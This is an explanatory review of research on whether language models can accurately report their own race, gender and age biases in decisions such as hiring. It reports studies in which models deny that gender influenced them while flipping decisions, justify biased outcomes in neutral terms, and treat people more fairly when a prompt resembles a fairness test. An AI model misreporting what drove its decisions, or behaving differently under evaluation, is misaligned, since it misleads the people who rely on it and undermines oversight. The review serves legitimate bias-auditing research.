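# Whether language models can accurately report their own demographic biases when asked

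## What it means for a model to report its own bias

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are increasingly used to help decide who gets a job interview or a loan, among other things. They can also answer questions about those decisions, including whether race, gender or age affected them. Researchers can check these answers against the model's behaviour because a model, unlike a human recruiter, can judge the same application twice with no memory of the first time.

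In a hypothetical hiring case, an employer gives a model a job posting and the profile of an applicant called Laura, and instructs it to act as a hiring manager and reply "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this set-up with fourteen models. The model replies "no". The employer asks whether the applicant's gender made a difference, and the model says it did not. The employer then changes only the name, from "Laura" to "Daniel", runs the application again and gets a "yes".

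A self-report is what a model says about its own behaviour when asked, such as whether gender affects its decisions. Researchers can test that behaviour with paired prompts, which are identical except for one demographic attribute, such as two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the model's decision reverses between the two prompts, the reversal is called a flip. The model's measured sensitivity is how much its decisions change when only that attribute changes.

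Laura is invented, but *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) found the same pattern in a benchmark about conflicts of values rather than hiring. Models saw the gender of each person in a scenario and had to label whether gender influenced their choice. Some models frequently changed their decision when the experimenters swapped the genders, but still labelled gender as having no influence.

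Such a "no" is false if the information did influence the model's answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence behaviourally: a piece of information influenced an answer if removing it, with everything else fixed, changes the answer. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "mattered". If Laura's gender only reinforced a rejection that the model would have issued anyway, the denial was true by this definition.

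A model can also be biased overall even when it could truthfully deny bias in nearly every individual decision. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, treated a White-named and a Black-named version of the same candidate differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. In 953 of those, the White-named candidate got the interview. The model therefore favours White names overall, but the statement "race did not change this decision" would be true about 94% of the time. Holroyd (2014) makes a similar distinction for people, between not knowing that one has a bias and not knowing that it is influencing a particular decision.

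### How training shapes the decision and the answer

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The "no" to Laura is the token it picked after the instructions and the application. The later statement about gender comes from the same process, applied to text that also contains the "no" and the employer's question.

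Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts a huge body of mostly human writing well. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to give it a particular behaviour. Alignment training is the part of this later training that aims to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. In one common form, people compare several answers to the same request, and developers then train the model to give answers more like the ones people preferred.

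These stages shape a model's decisions and its statements about those decisions in different ways. A model can absorb the patterns of human hiring from human writing. Gao and colleagues suspect that alignment training then pushed those patterns the other way, since their one model from 2023 favours White and male names and the later ones mostly do not. This remains a hypothesis because they compared finished models and did not vary the training themselves. Alignment training also teaches a model what to say about bias. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Lin and Li (2025) conclude that developers' safeguards have made openly biased statements nearly imperceptible, but that biased decisions can persist. Their example is a model that rejects the premise of "Are men better at leadership?" but still favours men when it fills leadership posts.

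The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that ordinary training gives little reason to expect a model's reports about itself to be accurate. Pretraining rewards predicting other people's text, preference training rewards answers that users like, and training on mathematics or code rewards correct solutions. None of this requires a model to track its own workings. The essay adds that the word "I" in the training text almost always referred to some other writer, so there is no obvious reason why a model would connect a first-person sentence to its own internal states. This argument rests on how training works, not on experiments, and the essay allows that developers could deliberately train models to introspect.

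### What counts as demographic bias

Demographic bias here means a difference in decisions that comes from a demographic attribute alone. It can favour any group. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names, and 1.92 points more often for men than for women. Every later model that Gao and colleagues tested showed either no significant gap or a gap in the opposite direction. The largest of these opposite gaps were 3.01 points in favour of Black names (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.80 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku).

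The size of the gap depends on the setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple hiring prompts on which models showed little bias, then added realistic details such as a company's name, its description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then consistently favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, even though every prompt warned against bias.

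Current models do not consistently favour women and minorities. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models scored and shortlisted anonymised résumés containing subtle cultural cues. Male-associated résumés ranked 0.79 to 1.15 places above female-associated ones in all four ethnic groups. When models instead compared résumés two at a time, they favoured male-associated résumés among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but female-associated ones among Indian and Malay candidates.

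This makes accurate self-report harder, because a model that relied on the general knowledge that employers have discriminated against women would get the direction of its own bias wrong in many of these tests.

Bias in this sense is also different from agreement with a stereotype. Psychologists separate explicit bias, which a person states or endorses, from implicit bias, an automatic association that can affect behaviour against the person's stated values. Lin and Li apply the distinction to models, using "explicit" for what a model says about groups and "implicit" for what appears in its word associations, stories and decisions. The labels need not imply that a model has an unconscious. A self-report of demographic bias doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is an explicit statement about something that usually appears only in behaviour.

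### Three ways a report can fail

One possible reason for a model's false denial is that it lacks the information to answer correctly. Laura's gender is in the prompt, but the model also needs some internal trace of the fact that her gender changed the decision.

Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's internal activity over texts about each of two groups, and used the difference between the averages as a direction representing race or gender. When they shifted the model's activity along that direction to a neutral midpoint, the hiring gaps usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. So the models represent race and gender internally, and those representations help to produce the biased decisions, but it doesn't follow that the models also represent this influence on their decisions.

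A second possibility is that the information exists but the answer draws on something else, such as a stock sentence about judging candidates on merit. The model could access the information, because the computation behind a later word can use internal states from earlier in the text. Models do sometimes report information of roughly this kind. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that models could report, with moderate accuracy, preferences that fine-tuning had given them.

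The model may also withhold information about its bias. If training rewarded it for denying bias, it could do so even when its internal state indicates that it is biased, and without any intent to deceive.

A model that wrongly denies a bias may lack the information about it, fail to use that information, or withhold it. An employer who asks the model about its bias sees the same "no" in each case. If rewording the question or rewarding candour produces the right answer, the model must have had the information and either failed to use it or withheld it. If nothing produces the right answer, the information was probably missing, though a failed search can't prove that. Correct answers need the same suspicion, because some models deny that a demographic attribute influences them whether or not it does. This denial is correct for a model that treats paired prompts, which differ only in that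 attribute, alike, but it is still no evidence of self-knowledge.

### Being asked and volunteering

A model can also reveal a factor without being asked about it, in the reasons it gives for a choice. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared the reasons models gave for recommending a physician with the factors that moved their recommendations. Patient ratings appeared in 57% to 91% of the reasons, depending on the model, and price in 42% to 56%, roughly in line with their measured importance. Gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of 21,143 reasons, although they accounted for 3.0% and 3.5% of the measured importance. Karvonen and Marks saw the same in hiring, where the reasoning models wrote before deciding justified biased outcomes in neutral-sounding terms.

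These omissions are weaker evidence than a false denial, because a short, honest explanation names the main reasons and might leave out a factor that carries 3% of the weight. This is a less convincing explanation when the factor is left out practically every time. Asking about the factor directly rules it out, but a direct question also suggests an answer. The model may admit to a bias in a way that reflects the question more than the decision, or it may give a denial it was trained to give. The fact that a model doesn't mention gender therefore doesn't show what it would say if asked.

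### How well people do

Psychologists have found the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

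In another of their studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Almost no one volunteered the word pairs as a reason. When asked about them directly, about a third did agree that the pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports matched the actual effects poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have affected.

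Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by consulting a theory about what would plausibly cause them, not by observing the actual causes. The explanations are right when the theory happens to be right. The two concede that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

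On this account people ought to do fairly well with gender and race, which everyone knows can sway a hiring decision. But people apply such knowledge mainly to others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) had 24 Stanford students rate how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. In a second study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than their peers. After reading a description of this tendency, only 19 of the 79 accepted that it had affected their ratings. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to people trusting introspection to reveal biases that tend to work outside awareness. The 2002 studies concerned errors such as taking credit for success, not discrimination.

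Research on implicit attitudes is closer to demographic bias, and people show more self-knowledge in it. The Implicit Association Test infers the strength of an association, such as that between women and family, from how quickly someone sorts words and pictures. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) pooled 17 studies in which people predicted their own results for five pairs of social groups. Predictions and results correlated at .56 on average, after correction (.61 in the laboratory, .37 online). *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) found a correlation of .63 for gender stereotypes. People's own predictions were also more accurate than those of randomly chosen others, which suggests that they drew on more than common knowledge.

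*Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* challenges that reading. The experimenters created new attitudes in 4,448 participants, pushing the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. Participants' predictions of their implicit attitudes then failed, or held only for people whose two attitudes still agreed. Participants seem to have inferred their implicit attitudes from their stated opinions rather than observing them directly.

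Some of this work also distinguishes lacking information about one's biases from failing to use or admit it. In six studies, Hahn and Gawronski found in *Facing one's implicit biases* that people became readier to acknowledge racial bias after they had to predict their test results. Goedderz and Hahn (2024) found in *Awareness and Calibration* that people predicted the pattern of their biases about as well for social groups as for foods, but tended to call a preference between groups "mild" when they would have called a food preference of the same strength "moderate" or "strong". But someone could predict that a test will show they strongly associate men with careers and still not know whether that association led them to reject a particular applicant.

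The best human results concern actual choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant choose 100 times between two homes or two films that varied on nine attributes, then report how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The reported weights correlated with these estimates at .80 and .86 on average in the two studies of homes and at .57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted .44 for the homes. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to .75 and .82.

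Morris and colleagues also paid other people to work out a participant's weights from all the choices that participant had made. These observers were less accurate than the participants, by .17 for homes and .25 for films, which suggests that participants had privileged access, meaning information that an observer with the same data lacks. But nobody in these studies chose between people, and anyone would willingly give the size of a home as a reason, so it is unclear whether participants would have been as accurate about the weight they gave to an applicant's gender.

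## Measuring what race, gender or age does to a model's decisions

Morris and colleagues could check people's reports because they had separately estimated, from those people's choices, how heavily each attribute counted. A model's statement that gender played no part in a decision needs a similar check, which paired prompts can provide. But the result used to check the self-report can depend on how researchers word the case, how they signal gender and what they calculate from the answers.

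### From a written case to a pair of decisions

Many audits follow the procedure that Tamkin, Askell and colleagues described in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), and other researchers have widely reused the paper's decision questions. They had a language model propose topics for decisions about people, such as approving a loan or granting parole. For each topic, the model wrote a template that briefly described a person, with placeholders for age, race and gender, and ended in a yes-or-no question. "Yes" always had to be the outcome the person would want, so a higher chance of "yes" means better treatment. The researchers read all 96 templates and kept 70. They dropped those about children, for example, because filling in the ages would have made some of the children 90 years old.

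They filled the placeholders in two ways. In one version the text states the attributes, as in "a 30-year-old white female accountant". Nine ages, three genders and five racial groups make 135 variants of each template, or 9,450 prompts in all. In the other version the text gives an age and a name, such as Jalen Washington, that people associate with a particular race and gender. Economists have long used such names to test employers, by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the name.

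The model, Claude 2, then had to answer "yes" or "no". Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability of each word, not just the word the model would have picked, and converted the two probabilities into a logit difference:

L = log( p(yes) / p(no) )

L is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and 1 when "yes" has a 73% chance. Converting probabilities to L helps when a model nearly always says "yes". If white applicants already get a "yes" 95% of the time, another group's rate can be at most 5 percentage points higher, but L has no upper limit.

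Finally, Tamkin and colleagues estimated how much L changed, on average over the 70 questions, when the person was not a 60-year-old white man. Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of these gaps but mostly not their direction. Emotional wording enlarged the gaps, and a formal bulleted list shrank them.

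Researchers can also compare each decision with one made on the same case with the demographic information removed. In the experiments in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models could send such a version to a copy of themselves. Swapping an attribute and removing it can give different results. If a model accepted an anonymous applicant but rejected both Laura and Daniel, researchers would find an effect of gender by removing the information but not by swapping it.

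### The average gap and the flip rate

Suppose a researcher has N pairs of applications, each with one version for a woman and one for a man. In b of the pairs only the woman gets a "yes", and in c of them only the man does. Three summaries are common:

average gap = (b − c) / N

flip rate = (b + c) / N

mean absolute change in logit difference = (1/N) × Σ |L(woman) − L(man)|

The average gap equals the women's rate of "yes" minus the men's, because pairs in which the woman and the man get the same decision cancel out. The flip rate counts every reversal, in either direction. The third measure also counts changes in either direction, including those too small to reverse a decision.

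The summaries can disagree completely, as in this invented example with six applicants:

| Applicant | L as a woman | L as a man | Decision as a woman | Decision as a man | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | yes | no | +0.8 |
| 2 | −0.3 | +0.5 | no | yes | −0.8 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | yes | no | +0.6 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.1 | no | yes | −0.6 |
| 5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | yes | yes | −1.0 |
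| 6 | −2.0 | −3.0 | no | no | +1.0 |

Women and men each get three "yes" decisions, so the average gap is zero. Yet four of the six decisions (67%) flip when the gender changes, and L moves by 0.8 on average. Applicant 5 gets a "yes" either way, but the chance of a "yes" is 88% as a woman and 95% as a man. The model would be right to report that it does not favour men over women, but wrong about most of its decisions if it reported that gender makes no difference to them.

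Something similar happens with real models. The counts that Gao and colleagues published for their hiring test, with 24,024 pairs per model, include these:

| Model | Average gap (White minus Black, points) | Only the White name got "yes" | Only the Black name got "yes" | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
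| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b reversed its decision twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but almost equally in both directions, so it shows no significant racial gap. Gemma-4-31B rarely reversed a decision, but when it did, the Black-named candidate gained nearly twice as often as the White-named one. Its gap is small but statistically significant. Ranking these models by bias would give a different order for each column.

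### How many flips are noise

A flip can come from chance rather than the attribute, because programs usually pick a model's next token partly at random, in line with its probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program takes the most probable token.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's decisions change when it is given the same input repeatedly. The researchers had a model make a series of clinical decisions about 16 invented patients, ten times per patient with identical descriptions, and compared the runs in pairs. The decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across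 six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated the variation in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own machines, but not in a model accessed through an outside service.

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero too, but they also used outside services and did not report running identical applications more than once. An unknown share of the flips in the table above may therefore have nothing to do with race.

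Subtracting the noise is harder than it looks. If a model says "yes" to the woman with probability p and to the man with probability q, and each version runs once, the chance of a flip is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues rearrange this as:

expected flip rate = ½ [ 2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q) ] + (p − q)²

The part in brackets is noise, meaning how often the decision on the same version would change on a second run. Only the squared term comes from gender. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the man has a substantial advantage of 10 points, but 49 points of the expected 50% flip rate are noise. A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore poor evidence that a model is fair.

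The direction of the flips is more informative, because noise should produce as many one way as the other. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would allow. GPT-3.5-turbo's counts of 953 and 443 clearly do. But the test would miss the effects in the invented example above, because they cancel out across applicants. To detect such effects, researchers have to run both versions of each case many times.

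Models also react to wording that shouldn't matter. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender was switched and 14.1% when a sentence was merely paraphrased, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also rechecked an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than harmless rewording did. This comparison with rewording can detect bias, since it found a clear gender effect in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

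Sensitivity to wording complicates the behavioural definition of influence. Suppose a model changes its diagnosis when a patient's gender is switched, but denies that gender played a part. If replacing "complains of" with "reports" would also have changed the diagnosis, the first change is weak evidence about gender in particular, and therefore weak evidence that the denial is false.

Yang and colleagues found that measures based on probabilities detect real effects far better than the flip rate, which misses any change that doesn't reverse the model's decision. For example, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% doesn't count as a flip, although it lowers the log-odds L from 2.9 to 1.7.

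### What hiring studies found in 2026

Paired prompts show whether an attribute matters, but not how it compares with everything else in an application. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, measured both at once. They had 29 models choose between two candidates who differed in qualifications as well as demographics, with 70,800 choices per model spread over 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and whether they had a disability. The researchers then fitted this equation to the choices:

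log [ P(choose i) / P(choose j) ] = Σ β × (difference in each demographic attribute) + Σ δ × (difference in each qualification) + a term for the order of presentation

Each β or δ is an attribute weight, estimated from many decisions, that measures how heavily one feature counts. In the 20 models with alignment training, the weight was +0.119 for being a woman, +0.079 for being Black and −0.066 for having a disability. It was +0.122 for a year of education and +0.522 for a year of work experience. Being a woman counted about as much as a year of education, but less than three months of work experience. All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates.

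These results also bear on Gao and colleagues' suspicion that alignment training reversed the bias. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after alignment training. The weight on being a woman rose from 0.026 to 0.126, and the weight on being Black from 0.019 to 0.096. Alignment training therefore seems to push decisions towards women and Black candidates. But the earlier versions already leaned slightly that way, so in these models the training strengthened a preference rather than reversing one.

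The word "amplifies" in the title also needs qualification. Before alignment training, the models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, and afterwards they responded much more to all of it. The weight on a year of education, for example, rose from 0.021 to 0.097. Demographic attributes moved more decisions than before, but measured in years of education, the advantage of being a woman grew only from about 1.2 to 1.3, and the penalty for a disability fell from about 1.6 to 0.9. A model could therefore give two different correct answers about its gender bias, depending on whether it was asked how much gender matters or how much gender matters compared with education.

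Gao and colleagues found bias in a similar direction using names instead of stated attributes. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and ordered the models by release date, from May 2023 to April 2026. Nine of the thirteen models released after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured Black names, though two of those nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of twelve models favoured women. Among OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, a 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and a March 2026 model showed no significant gap.

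Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested twelve neutral profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, presenting every profile under 40 names. The models rated the profiles from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black-named candidates did 0.2 points worse than White-named ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better.

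Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to test what their method could detect. They reliably recovered the larger ones but could not distinguish the smallest from zero. Their results therefore rule out a large average bias under these conditions, but not a small one. Hiring ratings slightly favoured Black names, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale. These results are all averages, so they don't show how often changing the name reversed an individual decision.

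Self-reports are also harder to test when measured bias is near zero, because even a model that always denies bias will then be right about its average bias. To test whether a model has any insight into its bias, researchers need tasks on which it shows bias.

### Different signals for the same group

An employer rarely tells a model an applicant's race, but the model may get a signal of it from a name, a way of writing or a history of earlier conversations. The researchers' choice of signal matters because different signals can lead to different treatment.

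Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts to test how signals of a user's race or gender changed three models' advice on health, salary negotiations or legal problems, compared with no signal. The signal was a first name, a stated label, earlier conversations or, for race only, African American English. The right advice never depended on the user's race or gender. The type of signal affected the advice more than the identity it conveyed. The changes correlated at about .98 between Black and White users with the same type of signal, but at only about .66 between different types of signal for the same group.

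The direction of the bias also changed with the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage. The same was true of gender. Researchers using just one signal would have contradicted the majority of the signals about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

Models often don't pick up signals of a user's race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it recognised Black users 99% of the time from a stated label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from names and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Signals also carry other information. Dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary of the request, and earlier conversations add topics and length to the prompt. OLMo2-7B never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers differed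 more between dialect and standard English than the other two models' answers did. If it denied that race had affected its advice, it might be right that it hadn't classified users by race, but still be treating many Black users differently because of how they write.

Models sometimes treat people more favourably when a prompt states their group than when it only implies it. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2 favoured non-white people more strongly when the prompt stated their race than when names implied it. With names, the advantage for Black people was no longer significant.

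Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, looked for the same pattern in 100 everyday moral dilemmas. One version of the prompt stated the race and gender of the people who might be involved, and another required the model to work these out from a logic puzzle. The researchers compared both with the model's decision when it had no demographic information, and counted how often learning a person's identity turned the decision against that person. Averaged over 13 models, this happened 4.4 points more often with the puzzle than when the prompt stated race and gender. Decisions turned in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often with the puzzle.

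Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave better when a prompt resembles a fairness test. The models almost always solved the puzzle correctly, so they weren't just mixing people up. But in a further experiment, Shafiei and colleagues found that the extra work of solving the puzzle accounted for most of the difference in the smaller open models. Their conclusion fits the most advanced models better, although GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B treated people slightly more favourably when the prompt included the puzzle.

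### When the test itself changes the result

The format of a decision can affect the result as much as the demographic signal does. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for charitable aid under names that suggest different ethnic groups. When the models rated the requests one at a time, Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than White claimants on a five-point scale. When the models ranked the requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants. Both effects are small, but they point in opposite directions.

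Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage but did not find it. When they reran Lukk's requests on their five models, the effects were in the same directions as Lukk's but too uncertain to count as a replication. The reversal may depend on something in the charity requests. It may also depend on the ranking task, since Vohra and Ravikiran let models give two candidates the same rank.

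Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the claimants' situations also differed, which made the comparison less obvious, equal splits by race fell to 2%. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of this rise may be chance, because absolute gaps grow whenever the amounts vary more, and the amounts hardly vary when most splits are equal.

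Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier prompts and asked what the prompts were for. The models described 89% of the obvious demographic comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, which offers some support for the idea that they had recognised a test and behaved accordingly. But they also described 89% of the comparisons in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed as tests of fairness or bias, and they gave tied ranks in every case of both kinds. Equal treatment may be the right response to applications of equal merit, whether or not the model detects a test.

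Measured recognition also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When rankings contained no demographic comparison, models still chose "a test of fairness" from a list of purposes for 74% of them, but suggested it in their own words for only 5%.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, being listed first also raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic effect they measured on the same scale, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that order mattered more. A researcher who always listed the women first could mistake this effect for a bias towards women.

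### What a report can be accurate about

An employer could ask a model whether it would have rejected Laura if she had been a man. Running the case once as Laura and once as Daniel gives an unreliable answer when the decision is close. Running each version many times might show that Laura had a 40% chance of an interview and Daniel a 60% chance. The accurate report would then be that being a woman lowered her chances, rather than that gender changed the decision or made no difference.

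The employer could also ask about a task, such as whether gender affects the model's decisions when it screens applications for this job. Checking the answer requires many pairs of applications, all with the same instructions and the same way of signalling gender. The question has to specify whether it is about the average gap or individual decisions, because a denial can be correct about the average even if gender changes some decisions. An attribute weight instead measures how much gender counts relative to experience or education.

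Reports about a general tendency, such as "I am not biased against women", are the hardest to check. No single measurement corresponds to them, because the direction of a bias can change with the task, the format and the demographic signal. A more specific statement is more likely to be right. Any of the 20 aligned models that Wang and colleagues tested would be correct to say that it tends to favour women slightly when choosing between candidates whose résumés state their gender. The five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested with names did not show this preference.

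## How the question is put and how the answer is scored

An employer can ask a model in several ways whether Laura missed out on an interview because she is a woman, and small differences in wording can change the answer. In one experiment, changing a few words reduced the share of answers that reported a possible influence from nearly 100% to under 10%, with the same models and tasks. The share of correct answers can also be a misleading score, because a model that never reports any influence will be right most of the time.

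### Four forms of the question

| Form | Sample wording | What can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General | "Are you biased against women?" | An average over many pairs, in a task that the researcher has to pick |
| Forecast | "Would your decision change if she were a man?" | The same application, run as Daniel |
| Look back | "Did her gender change your decision?" | The same application, run as Daniel or without any gender |
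| Weight | "From 0 to 100, how much does gender count in your decisions, next to experience and education?" | Attribute weights estimated from many decisions |

Models often answer the general form of the question with a statement of principle. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, then had them choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. A model that answers "yes" and then chooses "she" for the nurse has violated its stated principle, but its first answer isn't a false self-report, because that answer didn't predict which pronoun the model would choose. Much of the research on "stated" and "revealed" preferences compares principles with choices in this way, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models can report their own biases.

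When asked how it makes decisions, a model can also answer with how decisions should be made. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between applicants for immigration to the United States, using 10,000 pairs in all, and also interviewed both models about how they decided. When asked about the influence of gender, GPT-3.5 replied that gender "should not influence immigration decisions". Yet both models favoured women. The estimates imply that GPT-3.5 would pick a woman over an otherwise identical man about 58% of the time, and GPT-4 about 63%. Because GPT-3.5's reply is about how decisions should be made, its choices don't make the reply true or false, though an employer would probably take it as a denial of bias.

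Mao and Zhao also asked the models to rank the attributes by importance. Gender was among the least influential of the nine attributes in the models' actual choices, so a model could correctly rank it low and still be wrong to deny that it mattered. Both models are now old, but the difference between asking how an attribute ranks and asking whether it mattered doesn't depend on their age.

Models' general descriptions of themselves match their behaviour poorly, even when the questions are written for language models. Earlier researchers had mostly used personality tests written for people, which might have explained the poor match. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced these tests with 300 items about things that models do, such as agreeing with users too readily or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered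 every item 30 times. The answers still did not track the models' behaviour, except on wordiness.

A forecast is easier to check because it names a specific change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) planted a hint in a prompt, such as the user's own opinion. After the model answered, they asked it whether its answer would change if the hint were removed. This combines a forecast with a look back, since the model can see its earlier answer. A pure forecast, or self-prediction, would come before any decision.

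Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models either a text or an image and asked them to name the answer they would give with both, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. When the researchers supplied the missing text or image, the typical model changed its answer for 70% of the films whose genres it had to identify. But the typical model predicted a change in at most 10% of cases on each of the four tasks. The models mostly repeated the answer they had already given, which is correct whenever nothing changes. Similarly, a model that flatly denies that gender affects its answers is correct whenever gender makes no difference.

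To have a model report what influenced its answer, researchers can ask an open question afterward or require a report in every answer. *Did the Model Use That?* had models end each response with a line naming the supplied information they had relied on, or "none". The model then has to mention the influence without being asked a leading question about it.

Asking a model for the numerical weight it gives each factor allows the most detailed comparison, because researchers can compare each number with an estimate from the model's choices. Plunkett and colleagues did this for preferences that models had acquired through fine-tuning. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* instead asked what the model would have decided if it hadn't known the applicant's race or gender. Researchers can compare that answer with the model's decision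 when the information is removed.

### "Could" and "did"

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small independent study, tested a single choice of words. It used anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just mentioned. Two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, estimated 30 quantities after reading a badly wrong figure for each. For example, the prompt about Senegal's population, which is about 18 million, mentioned sources that put it at 54 million.

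In the first version, the models also had to list anything in the prompt that could bias their estimate. They included the wrong figure in nearly 100% of trials. In the second version, they had to list only what had changed their estimate from what it would otherwise have been. They included the wrong figure in 8.9% of trials when the list came before the estimate and in 5.0% when it came after.

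Both sets of answers can be reasonable, because a wrong figure could bias an estimate even in cases where it didn't. But the first set didn't help identify when the figure had actually influenced an estimate. The figure shifted the typical estimate by 15% or more in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and question, and the models named it just as readily in the other 52.

With the second wording, the answers were somewhat informative. In the 24 trials where the estimate had moved at least 15% towards the wrong figure, the models named that figure 42% of the time, compared with 4.5% in the other 336 trials.

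That selectivity is fragile. In seven of the eight combinations where the figure mattered, the model had typically just repeated it as its own estimate, which must be among the easiest influences to notice. The selectivity also disappeared when the model judging the lists counted remarks that the figure might have had an effect as naming it. The experiment covered two models from one developer and tested only anchoring, not bias involving race, gender or age. Models may have learned to deny gender bias but not anchoring, so "could her gender bias your decision?" might draw far fewer admissions.

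More precise wording doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, an open model was told to name a piece of information only if its answer would change without it, but its reports were still about as good as guesses. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), telling a model to predict its own behaviour explicitly, step by step, hardly changed its overall results.

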